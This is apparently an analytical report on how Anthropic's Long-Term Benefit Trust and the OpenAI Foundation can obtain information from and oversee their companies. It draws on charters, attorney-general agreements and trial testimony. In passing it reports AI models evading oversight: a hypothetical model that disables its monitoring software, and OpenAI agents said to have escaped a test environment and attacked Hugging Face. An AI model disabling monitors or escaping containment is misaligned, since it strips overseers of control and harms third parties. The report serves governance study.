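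These provisions can also change whenever the charter does. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic adopted an amended certificate on 7 May 2026. It adopted another in September, and loops expected a third just before the company listed its shares. Stein-Perlman took the five-day rule from a much older text, so the current period may be different.

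### What the trustees can ask for

The Trust's most useful known right is in a private agreement with the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement gives the trustees "a broad power" to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose.

This is much better than what section 220 offers an ordinary stockholder. As the designers describe it, the trustees can ask for more than board papers and a few other kinds of formal record, and they only have to connect their request to the Trust's purpose, not to their interest as stockholders. That purpose is the same as Anthropic's own, and Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a report on a misbehaving model had nothing to do with it.

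Anthropic can withhold information or resources for certain purposes. The designers give two examples: protecting confidential information about customers, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. The wording about expense favours the trustees, because Anthropic could hardly call it clearly unreasonable to email them an existing report, although it might refuse to spend months on new tests.

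The exception for customers could cause more trouble. If someone used a model to plan a cyberattack, the trustees might need to read the conversations to judge whether the safeguards had failed, and Anthropic could withhold them as customer data. It might offer a redacted account instead, but then the trustees would have to trust the company's choice of what to leave out. Because the designers give only examples of exceptions, the agreement may contain others, such as for legal advice or security secrets.

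A trustee at Anthropic who heard the rumour in the launch example could ask for the engineers' report that day. The report already exists, and unless it involved a customer's data, neither of the known exceptions would apply. The trustee would not need to swear an oath or prove to a judge that the report was essential. But without the rumour, the trustees would have had to think of asking whether the model had ever interfered with its monitoring.

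The designers' summary leaves out several practical terms, any of which could decide a dispute. They give no deadline for a reply, which matters when a launch is close. They do not explain who judges whether a request is reasonably appropriate, or whether one trustee can make a request alone. They also do not mention outside advisers or any duty on the trustees to keep information confidential, both of which an agreement of this kind would normally cover. The word "resources" might include money for an independent expert or a lawyer, or only some staff time. The trustees would have to find money to sue, and their Class T stock pays them nothing.

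The separate trust agreement, which sets out how the trustees govern themselves, was also private when loops wrote in early October 2026. He thought Anthropic might publish it during the listing, which was reasonable because a company that sells shares to the American public must generally file its charter and most important contracts as exhibits. Whether Anthropic filed either agreement is unconfirmed, and the designers' summary remains the main account of what the trustees may ask for.

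### Consultation and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The best-documented duty to consult is one the Trust owes to the company. The trustees must consult Anthropic before they appoint a new trustee, and also on certain other key matters under the Trust's organizing documents. The Trust's designers present this as a way to keep the two sides close. The trustees probably learn something about the company from these conversations, but the duty does not oblige Anthropic to tell them anything in particular.

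The Trust "advises leadership on major decisions involving AI risks and societal impacts", according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. This description does not establish that Anthropic has to seek the advice or wait for it. In 2023 Anthropic also expected its board to benefit from the trustees' insights, but that expectation is not a promise to ask for them.

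Anthropic made more definite promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sets rules for testing the company's models for catastrophic risks and strengthening safeguards as the models become more capable. In the policy's early days, Anthropic promised to share the test results promptly with both the board and the Trust. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter on the company's compliance, including any shortcomings, and would tell them sooner about a substantial failure. The stated aim was to give the Trust enough oversight to identify where the company was not complying.

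The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced two reports. A capability report set out the evidence on whether a model had become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, and a safeguards report set out the evidence that those safeguards worked. Anthropic was to give the trustees both reports before releasing the model. It was also to consult the trustees on changes to the policy, but the board had the final decision.

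These promises fill the largest gap in the Trust's other rights. The charter's known notice provisions do not cover test results, and the private agreement helps only trustees who know what to request. Under the 2024 policy, the trustees might have learned from a routine report, rather than a rumour, that a model tended to switch off its monitoring software.

Defenders of the arrangement call this meaningful oversight. They see the Trust as a backstop that keeps the company true to its mission, and they don't expect it to manage individual releases. Their view is fair if the reports are complete and reach the trustees early enough for them to act, but a promise to share a report before release is much less useful if the report arrives the evening before.

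Anthropic can also withdraw these promises. It has rewritten the policy since 2024, so the terms of that version may no longer be in force. Changes need board approval, which gives the trustees some protection because they elect several of the directors. But a director elected by the Trust could sincerely believe that shorter or less frequent reports would be better. If the reports stopped, the trustees could still request the underlying test results under the private agreement, provided they noticed the reports were missing.

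The board's safety and risk committee could be another good source. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. As directors, they can ask for raw test results and are probably free to tell the trustees what they find, though the Trust has no known right to make them do so.

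### Stein-Perlman's argument that the Trust may be powerless

These rights would mean little if Anthropic's stockholders could cancel them at will. In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that, as far as the public knew, stockholders could rewrite or abolish the Trust as soon as it did something they disliked. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a supermajority of stockholders it took to override the trustees, and outsiders did not know who held the votes or what the trust agreement allowed.

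The stockholders might never have to take away the trustees' powers, because trustees who knew they could lose them might avoid provoking the stockholders. The Trust would then look independent on paper, and nobody outside would see that the trustees had backed down.

Stein-Perlman also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence. He reasoned that the company could easily publish a few percentages, so it most likely withheld them because they would look bad. He objected to the secrecy because Anthropic kept citing the Trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety before profit. He did not claim that the Trust should be as powerful as possible, and he accepted that another group should perhaps be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or abused its position.

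The argument from silence is the weakest part of this case. Companies routinely keep agreements with their investors private, often out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. The point about trustees who hold back is stronger because it would apply even if everyone involved had designed the Trust in good faith.

The charter partly reassured him. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* he concluded that Class T stock lasts until the Trust decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot disempower the holder while the stock exists. He added that this reading "seems crazy" and that he had probably misunderstood something, since it was in tension with another article of the charter. He later thought, tentatively, that the charter's voting thresholds were reasonable. But he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality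 agreement and report any serious concerns.

The September 2026 charter supports his more generous reading, since loops found no stockholder override in it. But if the override is in the private trust agreement instead, as loops inferred, the charter protects the Class T share but not the trustees who control it. Stockholders might then be able to rewrite the trust agreement so that different trustees hold the share.

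There is also a private Voting Agreement. The charter implies that the Trust has signed it, and loops thinks it could bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trustees might have less freedom than the charter suggests to replace a director who told them nothing.

Earlier versions of the charter gave investors a further safeguard against a board that the Trust controlled. Certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director whom the preferred stockholders elected. A Trust that had elected three of five directors would have had only 60%. The investors' director could satisfy the requirement alone, while the Trust's own protective provisions only entitled it to be told. By September 2026 the approval requirement was no longer in the charter, although loops thinks that a private agreement with investors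 probably still gave that director some powers.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the Trust look less permanent than the September charter does. The Standard reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T stock "goes away", to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission acquires the stock. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the new holder might not want to use the stock's notice rights to protect anyone.

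Stein-Perlman was right that outsiders could not tell how secure the Trust was, and the September 2026 charter did not settle the question. The stronger suggestion, that the Trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked, remains unproven. The Trust has appointed several directors, but there is no public example of it defying stockholders on something they cared about, so their response to that is untested.

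### Who can enforce or remove the Trust's rights

Anthropic and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust, but only by holding the trustees to the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman at first worried that this role was a loophole that could let investors control the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this, but it fits the law on purpose trusts.

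If Anthropic breached its obligations to the Trust, for example by skipping a notice or refusing a proper request, the trustees would probably have to sue the company themselves, and members of the public could not sue for them. The case would almost certainly be in Delaware, because the Trust has an additional "Administrative Trustee", a Delaware trust institution whose narrow role is to ensure that the state's law and courts apply. The trustees would also have to consider how the stockholders might respond to a lawsuit.

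In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would presumably have been negotiating with directors they had chosen. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without anyone else's consent.

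The same rules covered the charter, the trust agreement and the key agreements between the Trust and the company, which very likely include the agreement on information. A large enough supermajority could therefore have removed the trustees' right to request information without changing their power to elect directors. That would attract much less attention than abolishing the Trust, and the trustees would be choosing directors with little idea of what was happening at the company.

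According to the Longterm Wiki's automated summary of an older charter, a weak source that needs checking against the charter itself, one way to amend the Trust's provisions at first required 75% of the voting power. This rose to 85% from November 2025, a year after the Trust's power to elect directors had fully phased in. Another route from that date depended on 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, possibly with further conditions. In 2024 Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, owned no voting shares, so they would not have counted towards these totals.

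Anthropic and the Trust's designers defend the override as a deliberate safeguard. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Morley and colleagues describe the supermajority as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions and becomes harder to use as the company gains experience and its technology grows more powerful.

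An override makes sense because the trustees choose their own successors, so without one, a Trust that became incompetent or pursued a private agenda could go on indefinitely. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic's 2023 account left out the percentages of votes needed to use it. An override works just as well when everyone knows how many votes it takes, and trustees who know the number is high have less reason to be timid.

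The listing changed who is likely to hold those votes. The founders now have a narrow majority of the general vote through their Class F share. According to one close reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E stock, and each employee's portion of that vote depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Class E stock expires when the Class F share does.

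Stein-Perlman was mainly worried about outside investors who might put profit before safety. After the listing, the people best placed to overrule the trustees work at the company or helped to found it. Trustees are most likely to press for information when they have begun to doubt the company's leaders, and those leaders include founders who help decide how the Class F share votes. To overrule the trustees, the founders would still need the employees' support. Some of those employees would know what the trustees had been asking about, and might have warned the trustees in the first place.

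## What the OpenAI Foundation may attend, approve and request

Outsiders can read much more about the OpenAI Foundation's rights than about the Trust's, because the attorneys general's conditions for the 2025 restructuring are public. The fullest text is the California memorandum, a six-page agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025). Delaware's conditions are largely the same, judging by the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain has matched the numbered paragraphs of the memorandum with those of the Delaware statement. The table below lists conditions that affect who receives what information.

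| Subject | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written approval of major corporate changes | 7 | 5 | The Foundation |
| Approval of safety and security actions | 9 | 7 | The SSC |
| Attendance at PBC meetings, with papers | 10 | 8 | The SSC's chair |
| Power to require safeguards or halt a release | 11 | 9 | The SSC |
| Access to research, models and employees | 13 | 11 | The Foundation |
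| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | The public |
| Regular meetings | 18 | 16 | The attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | 19 | 17 | The attorneys general |

The only parties to the memorandum are California's attorney general and the nonprofit, so the Foundation probably could not sue the PBC for breaching it. The Foundation's claims against the PBC depend on the PBC's charter and on contracts between the two organisations. A lawyer from one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which suggests there was little separation between the two sides at the time.

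### Attending the PBC's meetings

Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, which must include committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. He also receives everything managers regularly share with the board, plus anything else they share with it about AI safety and security.

These terms are generous for an observer. Companies often make an investor's observer leave when the board takes legal advice, but paragraph 10 contains no such exception and calls the chair's rights "full". However, the paragraph does not identify the document that obliges the PBC to admit him, and that document might contain exceptions.

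Paragraph 10's main weakness is that it covers only what the PBC's board receives. In the launch example, the report on the model that switched off its monitoring software stayed with the engineers, so Kolter would have had no right to it, however relevant it was to safety. A director of the PBC could have asked for the report, but paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to request papers or question managers.

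In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already linked suspicious activity to the test but had advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. If nobody reported the activity to the PBC's board, paragraph 10 did not entitle Kolter to hear about it.

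The wording also leaves a smaller gap, because neither category covers a paper that managers show the board only once and that is not about safety. Such a paper might describe a contract with a customer who expects a new model by a certain date, which would help Kolter understand why managers were in a hurry. He would probably hear the board discuss the contract, since he can attend the meeting, but he might not be able to read the paper.

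Only the chair has this right. Most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they receive its papers anyway. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's in September 2026, has no observation rights under the memorandum, so he depends on what Kolter and the shared directors tell him. Paragraph 10 does not address whether Kolter may pass on what he reads, although his observer role would be of little use to his committee if he could not.

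### Approving what the PBC does

Paragraph 9 gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The PBC and the nonprofit agreed to set out that right in a contract and to promptly send the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general.

The committee's authority dates from a unanimous written consent of 15 September 2024, a document that every director signs so the board can make a decision without meeting. The memorandum quotes one passage, under which the SSC oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The word "development" should extend that oversight beyond public releases to training and internal testing. The Hugging Face attack began during tests of unreleased models, so the practices that allowed it were within the committee's remit.

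Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee therefore doesn't have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, which would be difficult if managers held all the evidence. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

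An approval right is a better way to get information from managers than a power to halt releases. If the committee can only halt a release, the model launches on schedule unless the committee learns of a problem and acts in time. When a model cannot launch without the committee's approval, managers have a reason to bring it information early.

Suppose the company in the launch example had needed an SSC's approval. The committee would not have known that the engineers' report existed, but it could have asked, without a tip from a worried employee, whether the model had interfered with its monitoring in any test. It could then have withheld approval until the company answered, delaying the launch for as long as that took. Kolter has testified that his committee's requests for more data delayed some models.

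Paragraph 8 strengthens the committee's position by requiring its members, like the PBC's directors, to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Managers can explain that a delay will cost the company a lot of money, but the members may not treat that as a reason to approve the model without an answer. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the Foundation's own finances could still influence them. The Foundation's warrant, which rewards growth in OpenAI's share price, might bias the committee towards speed.

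The approval right also has limits, because someone has to decide which of the PBC's actions relate to safety and security, and in practice managers will usually decide first. A new flagship model is an obvious case, but a change to the software that isolates a test may look like routine engineering. The advice not to stop the suspicious test in June 2026 was a safety decision of some kind, but the responders seem unlikely to have sought a board committee's approval for it.

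The memorandum does little to clarify what the approval right covers. It describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI has not published a description of that practice. If the committee used to approve only major releases, the company could argue that the contract covers only those. The right is much broader if the committee also reviewed risky training runs. For this reason, Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording.

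Even a broad right to information would not guarantee honest or complete answers, because the committee would depend on what managers knew and chose to tell it. After approving a model, the committee could still require safeguards, but it would lose much of its leverage because managers would no longer be waiting for its permission.

The Foundation as a whole has a separate approval right over six corporate matters under paragraph 7. The PBC needs its prior written approval to:

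- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that contains the mission;
- agree to or complete a sale of material assets, or a transaction that the charter treats as a liquidation;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

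The Foundation should learn a lot about any such plan, because it can withhold approval until the PBC explains the plan. Anthropic's Trust has no known veto of this kind. None of the six matters is about a model's behavior, so paragraph 7 would not help with the engineers' report.

### Requesting research, models and employees

Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation its broadest right. It obliges the PBC to sign a Support and Services Agreement that lets the Foundation use the company's advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, software tools and employees free of charge. The PBC cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

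The right covers these resources only as far as the Foundation "reasonably requires" them to support its mission. A dangerous release could defeat that mission, so the Foundation should easily be able to justify requesting the engineers' report in the launch example. A request for every internal message about every model would be harder to justify, because the PBC only has to supply "reasonable" services and resources.

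One clause requires any arrangement for access to advanced research or intellectual property to preserve its value. The clause seems to govern how the Foundation gets access, not whether it does. For example, the PBC could reasonably ask a director to read a sensitive document at its offices, but should not be able to refuse access simply because the document is valuable.

If the Foundation and the PBC cannot agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This reverses the position under section 220, because the PBC would presumably have to persuade a court that the Foundation had acted unreasonably. The tie-break covers what the Foundation needs, but it may not settle a dispute about how to protect the intellectual property involved.

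Read this way, paragraph 13 is the strongest information right in either company's published documents. It extends to engineers as well as the board. With access to the model, the Foundation could have an expert repeat the test in which the model switched off its monitoring. It could also ask the employees who wrote the report whether they thought the test was faulty. Anthropic's trustees can also request information and resources, but nothing published gives them the final decision in a dispute.

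The wording of paragraph 13 is a serious argument against this reading. The paragraph is about services and resources and never uses the word "information", which the memorandum does use for the SSC chair's papers and for what the attorney general would receive. The purpose of paragraph 13 may be to help the Foundation's charitable work, for example by lending it models and engineers for medical research. The reference to "operational and programmatic support" fits that purpose well.

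In its account, the Delaware Department of Justice likewise lists access to OpenAI's technology alongside the Foundation's financial stake, as part of treating the nonprofit fairly in the restructuring. It mentions the company's safety mission and the nonprofit's control as separate concerns.

The broader reading still seems better. Research and employees are the main sources of information about a model, and a right to use them is of little value if the Foundation isn't allowed to learn anything from them. Paragraph 13 also refers to the Foundation's whole mission and makes no exception for oversight. But a court would start from the signed agreement, whose terms could be narrower than the memorandum's summary.

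The greater difficulty is that the right belongs to the Foundation, whose board, rather than the SSC or its chair, settles disputes. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, the board had 11 members by late October 2026, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's managers refused a request from Kolter's committee, nine of the 11 people who could overrule them would also be directors of the company.

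Those nine might well side with the committee, since as Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations, although the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Still, a board is unlikely to use a right it does not think it needs. Not For Private Gain reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect his full view, but it fits the narrow reading of paragraph 13 better than the broad one.

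The Foundation would get the most from using the two rights together. Because of the committee's approval right, managers must come to the committee before a launch, and the Foundation could use the Support and Services Agreement to get people to check what the managers say. Not For Private Gain has found no public evidence that the Foundation has dedicated staff for this work.

### The unpublished agreements

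Three documents would settle most of the uncertainty about these rights, and OpenAI had not published any of them by September 2026:

- The SSC approval contract should define which actions need the committee's approval, what papers managers must supply, and how long they must wait for an answer.
- The Support and Services Agreement should show whether the Foundation can use the PBC's research and employees for oversight, and who can make a request on its behalf.
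- The board consent of September 2024 should contain the committee's full authority, of which the public has seen only fragments.

California's attorney general should have the approval contract, because paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to provide it. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to provide the Support and Services Agreement, though the attorney general could ask for it. State officials may therefore know how strong the SSC's rights are, but the public has to rely on the memorandum's summary.

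The memorandum's wording still matters, because OpenAI would have broken its agreement with California if the approval contract turned out to give the SSC no real say over releases.

### What the attorneys general can learn and enforce

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

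Under paragraph 18, senior people from the PBC must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda beforehand and give the office timely information about the company's operations and progress.

The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings between the attorney general and the SSC, the committee that approves releases, though the attorney general can ask to meet its members. Most of the meetings it does provide for are with the company's managers, on whom the Foundation also relies. A problem that managers hid from the Foundation could easily stay hidden from the state too.

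Paragraph 19 provides for advance notice. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the mission in the PBC's charter;
- a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N stock;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

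Delaware's version covers the first three. The California notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days start only when it does. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. These terms are much better than the five days' notice that an early version of Anthropic's charter gave the Trust, but an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade OpenAI or a court to stop the change. Releasing a dangerous model does not trigger any notice.

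Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. If it had, he could argue that he was no longer bound by that promise, although undoing the restructuring of such a large company would be very hard.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued the Foundation and the PBC in the same court, though on other grounds. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In late September, the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,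 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell him that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes his overall account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

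No court has ruled on these claims yet. If Bonta is right, even a state official with subpoenas and quarterly meetings could not get a full account of the incidents, and a part-time committee might struggle too. But the committee has the advantage that it can withhold approval of the next model until it gets answers.

The Foundation is also a defendant in the lawsuit, alongside the company it is supposed to oversee, and its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Yet if the broad reading of paragraph 13 is right, the Foundation could decide for itself that it needed a complete list of incidents, request one from the PBC, and give it to the state. There is no public sign that it has done so.

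### The missing annual report

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. This goes further than Delaware's benefit statement, which is due every two years and can stay private.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the first report. Not For Private Gain found none by September 2026, and there was no public sign of one in mid-November, more than two weeks after the first anniversary of the restructuring. On 10 November the announcements at the top of OpenAI's *Recent news* page were about products, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI could publish the report elsewhere.

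The memorandum calls for a report "at least annually" but sets no date. On the natural reading, the first report was due by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and is now late. OpenAI could argue that a report on the whole of 2026 would still be on time.

The public therefore has no official account of how the Foundation oversees the company. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when managers told the SSC about the incidents that preceded the Hugging Face attack, when the committee has delayed or halted models, and what staff and money it has. Paragraph 17 does not require OpenAI to include any of this. A report about medical discoveries and cheaper access to AI could satisfy its wording without mentioning the SSC. The PBC writes the report itself, and the memorandum does not require anyone else to check it.

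### What an IPO might change

OpenAI filed paperwork for an initial public offering in June 2026 but now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Selling shares to the public would not in itself end any of the Foundation's rights. The memorandum has no expiry date, and the Foundation keeps control of the PBC's board as long as it holds Class N stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up.

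Preparations for a listing could change the rights, however. Bankers or new investors might ask for a shorter approval process or a different class of stock that votes on directors. The Foundation would have to approve such stock in most cases, and it would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially weaken its own Class N stock. It would also have to notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority, though paragraph 11 does not specify how far in advance.

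The Support and Services Agreement has less protection. The PBC cannot terminate it alone, but the memorandum does not require either side to notify the attorney general if they agree to amend it. The two boards, which share nine directors, could narrow the Foundation's access to research and employees by amending it, without anyone outside knowing.

New stockholders could also put pressure on the directors. Not For Private Gain notes that the PBC's charter lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share had one vote and the Foundation still held 26%, removing a director it supported would take about nine in ten of the other votes. That is unlikely to happen often, but it would become easier as new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake.

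Some critics want California to act before the listing. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to assess whether the Foundation's structure provides independent oversight. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

An IPO might also make those rights easier to check. The SSC approval contract and the Support and Services Agreement both seem important enough that OpenAI would have to file them publicly, though it could ask to redact sensitive passages or argue that one of the contracts is not material. If OpenAI filed them, outsiders could see whether paragraph 13 lets the Foundation question an engineer about a failed test or only have engineers help with its charitable work.

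## How far the overseers depend on what management reports

Most of the Trust's and the Foundation's rights work only after somebody asks a question, and people rarely ask about events they haven't heard of. Even a right to question any engineer would not help a Foundation director who did not know that a test had failed. In the launch example, a trustee knew to ask about the disabled monitoring software only because a former employee had mentioned it.

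An overseer can learn somewhat more than management volunteers by asking broad questions, such as whether any model has interfered with its monitoring since the last meeting. But the answer will be useful only if managers know what happened and are willing to admit it. Some managers keep problems to themselves, and others never hear about them because teams several levels below don't pass them on.

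### Why a chief executive might tell a board less

A company's board both advises the chief executive and monitors the chief executive's decisions, and these two jobs can conflict. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models how this conflict affects what the chief executive tells the board. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but also allows the board to monitor more closely. Independent boards are tougher monitors, so a chief executive may be more reluctant to share information with them.

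In a simplified version of the original model, a chief executive benefits from telling the board more if A > p × L. Here A is the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, p is the increase in the chance that a better-informed board will block what the chief executive wants, and L is the harm to the chief executive if it does.

Suppose a chief executive values good advice about a product launch at 10 and would lose 100 if the board blocked it. Telling a friendly board everything makes it 5 percentage points more likely to block the launch. That is an expected loss of 5, less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive tells the board. A stricter board would become 20 percentage points more likely to block the launch. The expected loss would then be 20, so the chief executive withholds the information, even though the stricter board would have made better use of it. For this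 reason, Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best.

Much of this applies to the Trust and the SSC. Managers at both companies know far more than their overseers do, and both overseers have reasons to be strict. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the SSC's members must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The value of their advice is harder to judge. A former central banker and an astrophysicist could be very helpful on some questions, but Anthropic did not create the Trust to advise on ordinary business, and its managers can get advice from many others. If the model is right, Anthropic's managers have less reason to confide in the Trust than in most overseers.

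The chief executive in the model can choose freely what to disclose. OpenAI's managers have less freedom, because the SSC can withhold its approval until it gets an answer. If D is the harm that delay would do to them, telling the committee is worthwhile when A + D is greater than p × L. With D at 30, even the strict board in the example would be fully informed, because 10 + 30 is more than 20. The Trust has no known power to impose a similar penalty on a particular launch, so D is zero in its case unless the trustees are ready to replace a director over a missing report.

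Two other assumptions fit less well. In the model, the best board is the one best for stockholders, who would share in the gains from better advice. People outside the company get little from that advice and could suffer badly from a dangerous AI model, so a friendly overseer may leave them worse off. The model also assumes that the chief executive has the information, but in a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive may know no more than the board.

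The model does offer a better defense of OpenAI's overlapping boards than the company's own appeal to "fragmented governance". Managers may speak more freely to nine directors who also advise on the business than they would to a separate group of overseers. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board, could benefit if their colleagues pass on what they hear.

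### What OpenAI's board did not hear before November 2023

The nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had about as much legal power as an overseer could want, but some of its former members have since said they could find out little.

The fullest account is from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board at the time. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

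Toner repeated the ChatGPT story under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, she described a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. The journalist Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Toner had not been surprised to learn about ChatGPT from screenshots, because she was used to the board not knowing very much. Toner had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". The economic model predicts much the same of a chief executive with an independent board.

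The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, however. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project. It used a model that had been available for more than eight months. Almost nobody at OpenAI expected it to become so popular, and managers may not have thought the launch important enough to report to the board. That would still be a failure of reporting, but not evidence that anyone meant to hide the launch.

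The startup fund is a better example of the problem. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Even if that is right, it was the board's job to decide whether the arrangement created a conflict of interest. The directors could have asked at any time who owned the fund, but they had little reason to if they assumed the company owned it.

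The testimony on safety processes is more serious, though it mostly concerns what Altman told other executives. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that he had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If her account is accurate, Murati could have unknowingly given OpenAI's directors a wrong answer if they had asked her about the review.

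Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, testified that no board could accept such conduct. His opinion depended on Molo proving the allegations, and it was not Schizer's role to decide whether they were true.

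Altman defended himself in testimony as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson," the Associated Press reported (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He also complained that he was the one who lacked information when the board dismissed him. According to Lopatto, he testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him forthcoming on all relevant issues during six months of almost daily contact with the company.

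The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The investigators attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. In their view, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary did not address Toner's examples individually, so it neither confirms nor refutes them.

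The trial decided Musk's claims against OpenAI's leaders, but it did not establish what the old board had known either. The jury had only an advisory role, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports.

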